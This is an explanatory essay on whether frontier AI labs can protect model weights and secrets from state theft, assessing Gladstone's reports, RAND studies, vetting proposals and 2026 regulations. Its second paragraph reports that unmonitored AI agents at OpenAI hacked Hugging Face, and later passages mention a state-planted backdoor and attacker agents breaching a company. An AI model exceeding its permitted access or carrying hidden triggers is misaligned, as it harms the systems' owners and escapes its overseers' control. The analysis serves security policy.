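If the accusation is true, it fits RAND's warning about insiders, whom its experts generally agreed were a significant risk, and the view that labs know too little about the people they employ. A hidden microphone records conversations, which may include methods and business plans, but it can't copy a file of weights. The accusation alone doesn't show who would have received the recordings, so it isn't evidence of foreign espionage. The device's discovery is evidence that OpenAI's defences worked if it resulted from a routine search, but means little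 if it was luck.

Other events that summer relate only indirectly to the staff's complaints about theft. Transformer wrote that OpenAI had failed to monitor its AI agents properly and so missed many warning signs before the agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The 2024 report had described a major lab that tested enhanced agents with no monitoring, and the later failure makes that account more believable. Both cases concern what a model might do on its own, but a lab that doesn't watch its agents may also be slow to notice a person misusing the same computers.

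After the Hugging Face hack, current and former OpenAI employees told WIRED that the pressure to ship quickly had made it hard to give enough priority to "safety, security, and alignment". WIRED found them without Gladstone's help, and they described much the same trade-off as Gladstone's sources had more than two years earlier. They were talking to a reporter after an embarrassing failure, so they, like Gladstone's sources, may not be typical.

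### Whether security has improved

In 2025 the Harrises reported that several researchers thought lab security had "improved somewhat." This is worth taking seriously because it was inconvenient for their argument that the labs needed the government's help.

Other people's accounts agree with this. In 2022, Anthropic's whole security team was Ladish and one colleague, both working part-time. By February 2024 the company had a few dozen security staff and planned to double that number soon. Karnofsky credits the company's scaling policy with strengthening security further and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights.

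Such a limit relies on weights being large. At one megabit per second (a figure invented for illustration), an 800-gigabyte file would take about 74 days to send, which gives the lab many more chances to notice. A patient state might still succeed, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are effective and whether a lab can use them without harming its own work. The limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, because even a very slow connection can carry a few pages of notes. At Google, the engineer Linwei Ding got trade secrets out by pasting source files into a notes application and saving them as PDFs.

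Anthropic's monitoring caught part of the Cathedral activity, which is another sign of progress. But attackers have improved too, so a lab can strengthen its security every year without gaining much on them. Cathedral's software agents found a way into a company in less than twelve hours, even though it had a serious security team by then.

### What the 2024 report added

The general conclusion that labs couldn't resist a determined state was already public by March 2024. RAND had published its interim study the year before, and Ladish had given his talk a few weeks earlier. In 2022, he and the researcher Lennart Heim had written about how to protect AI companies from state attackers. But few people outside AI safety circles had read any of this, and Gladstone took this conclusion to the State Department, TIME and CNN.

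Most of what was new to outsiders was about opinion inside the labs. Ladish and RAND's experts had thought about security professionally. Gladstone reported that people who built the models also had low opinions of how their employers protected the models, that they joked about it with colleagues, and that some were worried enough to tell a government contractor. This is useful to know because an employer can dismiss an outside expert more easily than its own engineers.

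Better evidence came out within months. RAND's full study set out criteria for judging lab security in the spring of 2024, Aschenbrenner made similar complaints under his own name in June, and The New York Times reported the 2023 breach at OpenAI in July. After that, readers had little need for Gladstone's anonymous sources to judge whether a lab could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

However, Gladstone is still the main or only source for some claims, including the Harrises' 2025 claims that states regularly steal weights, that some executives shut down their researchers' requests for better security, and that OpenAI had the two flaws. These claims go well beyond what RAND or Karnofsky wrote. Nobody outside Gladstone seems to have confirmed the two flaws.

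## How labs, government and critics responded

Gladstone named no company in 2024, so each lab could treat the security claims as describing its competitors. None gave a detailed answer. Perrigo asked OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic for comment, and none responded immediately, though they may simply have missed his deadline. Three months later, The Washington Times got no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic either. OpenAI first commented on particular claims in 2025, after the Harrises named it in the story of the two flaws. It said only that the claims appeared outdated.

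Google DeepMind did reply to the newspaper. It said that it took security seriously, but its statement was mostly about its mission, its AI principles and its wish to share "research best practices" with the industry. It neither confirmed nor denied that its technical staff doubted its defences. The same article reported that in 2023 the company told members of the House of Representatives it was rethinking how it published its research because of what China might do with it. Someone close to the lawmakers, who met the team at its UK headquarters, thought it more focused on research security than university researchers were. University researchers are a low standard for comparison, though, and a publishing policy covers only what a lab chooses to release.

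A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to "crack down on" technical researchers whom they suspected of talking to the government, and that officials were "not even allowed to talk to people at the labs". The claim about officials can't be true as a general rule, since DeepMind had hosted members of Congress. The visible text gives no example of a crackdown. If labs are cracking down, anyone who collects testimony now will hear from fewer and more determined people than Gladstone did.

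### Officials

The State Department didn't reply to TIME in March, but in June it told The Washington Times in a statement that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources we and the interagency may reference". ("The interagency" means the departments that work together on an issue.) It added that people in AI held differing views on the nature and urgency of the risk.

The department distanced itself from the report but didn't dispute any of its findings. Its remark about differing views fits the question of whether AI might escape human control, on which experts disagree sharply. The remark fits the claims about theft less well, because the specialists who had looked at lab security, including Ladish and RAND's researchers, thought a top state could breach it.

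Some officials were more receptive in private. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, his team could pass on what frontier safety researchers were reporting to "basically any policymaker" and be taken seriously. Afterwards the debate polarised between companies lobbying for light regulation and people who wanted to halt AI altogether. If he is right, some of what lab staff said reached Washington by word of mouth more than a year before the 2024 report.

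A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told Harris and Harris that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, there would be "a significant appetite to shut this all down". Like several of the insiders, he hedged, saying only that the lab "might be" compromised. The brothers black out the lab's name and explain in a footnote that by "shut this all down" he meant moving the riskiest research out of vulnerable companies.

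### The proposals on lab security

Harris and colleagues wanted the executive branch to act first, within one to three years, because they thought ordinary policymaking was too slow. The executive branch would require AI developers to adopt interim safeguards, and an interagency task force would oversee those safeguards. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write permanent rules and issue licences. TIME reported that companies would need the agency's permission to train or release models above a certain amount of computing power. According to Mowshowitz, who read the full text, developers would also have a legal duty to safeguard model weights and could be liable if they failed.

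Requiring labs to secure their models makes sense if they guard them badly and won't fix this on their own. Lab employees complained about both problems, but the case no longer depends on their accounts. RAND also found that labs hadn't fully adopted ordinary precautions. Nevo's example of weak incentives is a backdoor that a foreign state hides in a company's AI for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

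Requiring a licence to train a model is a much bigger step than requiring better security, which Congress could do without deciding who may build one. The argument for licensing depends mainly on the fear that advanced AI will be uncontrollable or will help people make weapons, and complaints about access controls add little to that argument.

Gladstone also forecast that thefts would probably succeed without "direct U.S. government support", but didn't specify the kind of support in the sentence Perrigo quotes. In the public summary, it proposes federal money for security research and new security standards. Neither would do much by itself against a spy who already works at a lab, but warnings from intelligence agencies might. The staff's judgment is a fair argument for such help, since a company that can't keep out a foreign intelligence service on its own has reason to ask for it. RAND's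 researchers independently reached a similar view about SL5.

The most contentious proposal was a possible ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. According to TIME, Gladstone wanted the government to "urgently" consider one, with jail as a possible penalty. The proposal has almost nothing to do with the staff's complaints about theft, because a company that publishes its weights doesn't need to worry about someone stealing them. Edouard Harris conceded to VentureBeat that open models help safety research, but thought the risks would outweigh that benefit as models became more powerful. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked TIME whether the open-source community would simply move to Europe.

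NTIA, the Commerce Department agency for telecommunications policy, studied whether to restrict open weights and concluded in July 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence to do so, though it wanted the government to keep the option. Open weights also affect the value of security, because a thief gains little by stealing one company's model if another company has published one that is just as capable. The government would then have wasted much of any money it spent on protecting the first company's weights.

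### The dispute over computing thresholds

Critics who read the full text focused more on its numbers than on what the lab staff had said. Ben Brooks, an AI policy specialist, and Mowshowitz both objected to the thresholds, which sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. By Mowshowitz's account, light regulation would start at 10^23 operations and the duty to protect weights at 10^24. At 10^25, Gladstone considered models too dangerous to develop for now. An outside estimate put GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, at about 2.1 × 10^25. On those figures, the government would have banned training models that companies were already selling. TIME, however, described the example threshold for a ban as just above GPT-4's level.

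Mowshowitz liked the system of tiers but wanted higher thresholds. He thought security duties should begin no lower than 10^25 FLOP, and in practice at 10^26. He thought a ban should begin no lower than 10^27, a hundred times the figure he had read in the report. Allen doubted that a ban on large training runs would pass at any threshold, and told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt one without some outside shock.

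Edouard Harris replied in a comment under Mowshowitz's review. He wrote that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", showing how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any fixed figure would soon be out of date. The public summary supports him, as it says that regulators should set their own thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that people would treat an example in such a document as a proposal anyway. He was surely right, and the report could have avoided some of the trouble by repeating the warning next to every number.

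The method behind the numbers matters more for lab security than the numbers do. Harris and colleagues measure safety by what they call the AI breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a model that equals the best existing one. In their example, they aim to keep that time at 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent, under worst-case assumptions. To do that, a regulator would have to stop anyone without a licence from gathering chips that together perform more than about 4.4 × 10^17 useful operations a second.

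Someone who stole GPT-4's weights wouldn't need to train the model from scratch, so the breakout time would fall from 18 months to however long the copying took. Researchers told the Harrises that a single stolen method might make training ten times more efficient, which would cut 18 months to less than two months, unless the worst-case assumptions already allow for that. The thresholds would do little against a capable state unless the labs could also keep their secrets. The staff's doubts about security matter most to the 2024 plan on this point, which neither Mowshowitz nor Harris mentioned in their exchange about the numbers.

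Mowshowitz reported Gladstone's answer to the complaint that regulation would help China, which was that security rules favour American companies because rivals who can steal their work share their lead. He thought Gladstone had skipped the best opposing arguments, that governments regulate badly and that large companies bend rules to their own advantage. Security rules could also favour large companies, because a company with hundreds of security staff can meet a demanding standard more easily than a start-up can.

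### Hype and real threats

In *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, published by the financial news site TheStreet, Krietzberg interviewed David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Bader said there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". He thought the hype was about artificial general intelligence, which he believed was still a long way off. He endorsed the recommendation to safeguard the AI supply chain as a way to improve the poor security described in the report. He seems to have taken that finding from the report itself, so his comments don't independently confirm it, but they show that someone sceptical about catastrophe could still accept the part about security.

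Krietzberg, who had read the full text, was more critical of the evidence. He noted that Gladstone admits there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and relies on theory instead. He also reported Edouard Harris's later statement that only five to ten people had answered the poll on catastrophic risk. VentureBeat thought it "seemed strange" that Beall's super PAC had launched on the same day as an apparently non-political report. These criticisms are fair, but they concern the forecasts of catastrophe and the authors' politics. A reader who dismissed the report because of them would also have dismissed its security findings, which had better evidence.

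### Foreign-born staff

The 2025 report drew attention to insider threats, which Harris and Harris called "a big problem", partly because of the number of Chinese nationals at the labs. By their account, Chinese intelligence also uses American citizens, so a rule based on nationality would miss some of the people at risk.

In June 2026 the US government briefly came close to barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and kept its own foreign employees from using them. The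 department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier floated a ban covering foreign employees at all American labs, but companies objected and it was left out of that month's executive order.

The main argument against exclusion is that the labs would lose many of their best people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 had been born or educated abroad. By another count, 72 per cent of AI researchers educated in China work at American institutions. China is the main alternative employer and recruits actively. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert can quickly pass on a valuable method, which strengthens the objection. If a lab dismissed its Chinese researchers, some would take its algorithmic secrets home with them.

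Just Security proposes to vet people according to what they can reach. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who work with unreleased models would face a closer review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo checks like those for a security clearance, and these would continue while they held the job. Reviewers would look at conduct, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. If Google had repeated its checks during Linwei Ding's employment, it might have found that Ding, an engineer who stole its trade secrets, had founded a company in China. Reviewers would have more trouble spotting someone whose only tie is a parent whom foreign authorities could threaten.

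The plan works only if few people can access the model weights. If any OpenAI employee could have copied them, as the former researcher said, every employee would have needed the strictest checks. A lab would have to limit access first, which is one of the measures RAND called urgent.

California law is another obstacle, because an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the inquiry and let the candidate ask for a copy of the findings. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that employers shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Just Security suggests that federal agencies keep the sensitive material and give labs only a recommendation. That would solve the lab's problem, but an employee who lost access for secret reasons would have little chance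 of correcting a mistake.

### What outsiders can now check

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared four ways of getting labs to improve their security, drawing on seven existing American schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They gave the highest security rating to standards that Congress would write into law and a government body would enforce, with inspections, government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and protection for whistleblowers. This was the only option they rated as a defence against states, and they expected it to cost companies the most. They rated voluntary cooperation lowest on security.

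Governments have since adopted various weaker measures. The Paypers, a payments news site, described California's and New York's laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Reuters reported the federal commitments in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

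| Measure | Start | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028 |
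| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies |

The whistleblower rule in California's SB 53 would have been the most useful to Gladstone's sources. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The rule covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, so a security engineer who knew of an unfixed flaw would have a better claim to protection than a researcher who had read about it on Slack. According to Jeremie Harris, many of the speakers were afraid of losing their influence over decisions, which no law can protect.

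Incident reports will reveal less about theft than one might expect. Under SB 53 as enacted, copying a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy agency that copied a model might cause neither for years. New York's shorter reporting deadline doesn't help with a theft that the lab never notices. Its maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, since the law covers only companies that take in more than $500 million a year.

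Auditors could do more, because they can ask for access logs and compare them with what staff say. But what they measure determines whether they could confirm a claim like Gladstone's. If Illinois's auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own published framework, a lab that never promised to withstand a foreign intelligence service could pass every year even if it couldn't withstand one.

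Under the voluntary White House commitments, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. Until the standards appear, it is unclear whether auditors will test a lab against anything like a state-level attack.

None of these four measures requires a lab to withstand an attack by a state, though federal policy has come closer to that. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 stressed physical and cyber security at frontier labs, and LawAI, a legal think tank, cited Aschenbrenner's essay when it welcomed that part. Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum in early June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help secure the most advanced models, including by vetting staff. This is close to the direct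 government support that Gladstone called for, but it applies only to companies willing to take part. Agencies that help a lab this way could find out whether its staff were right to worry, though they would probably classify what they learned.
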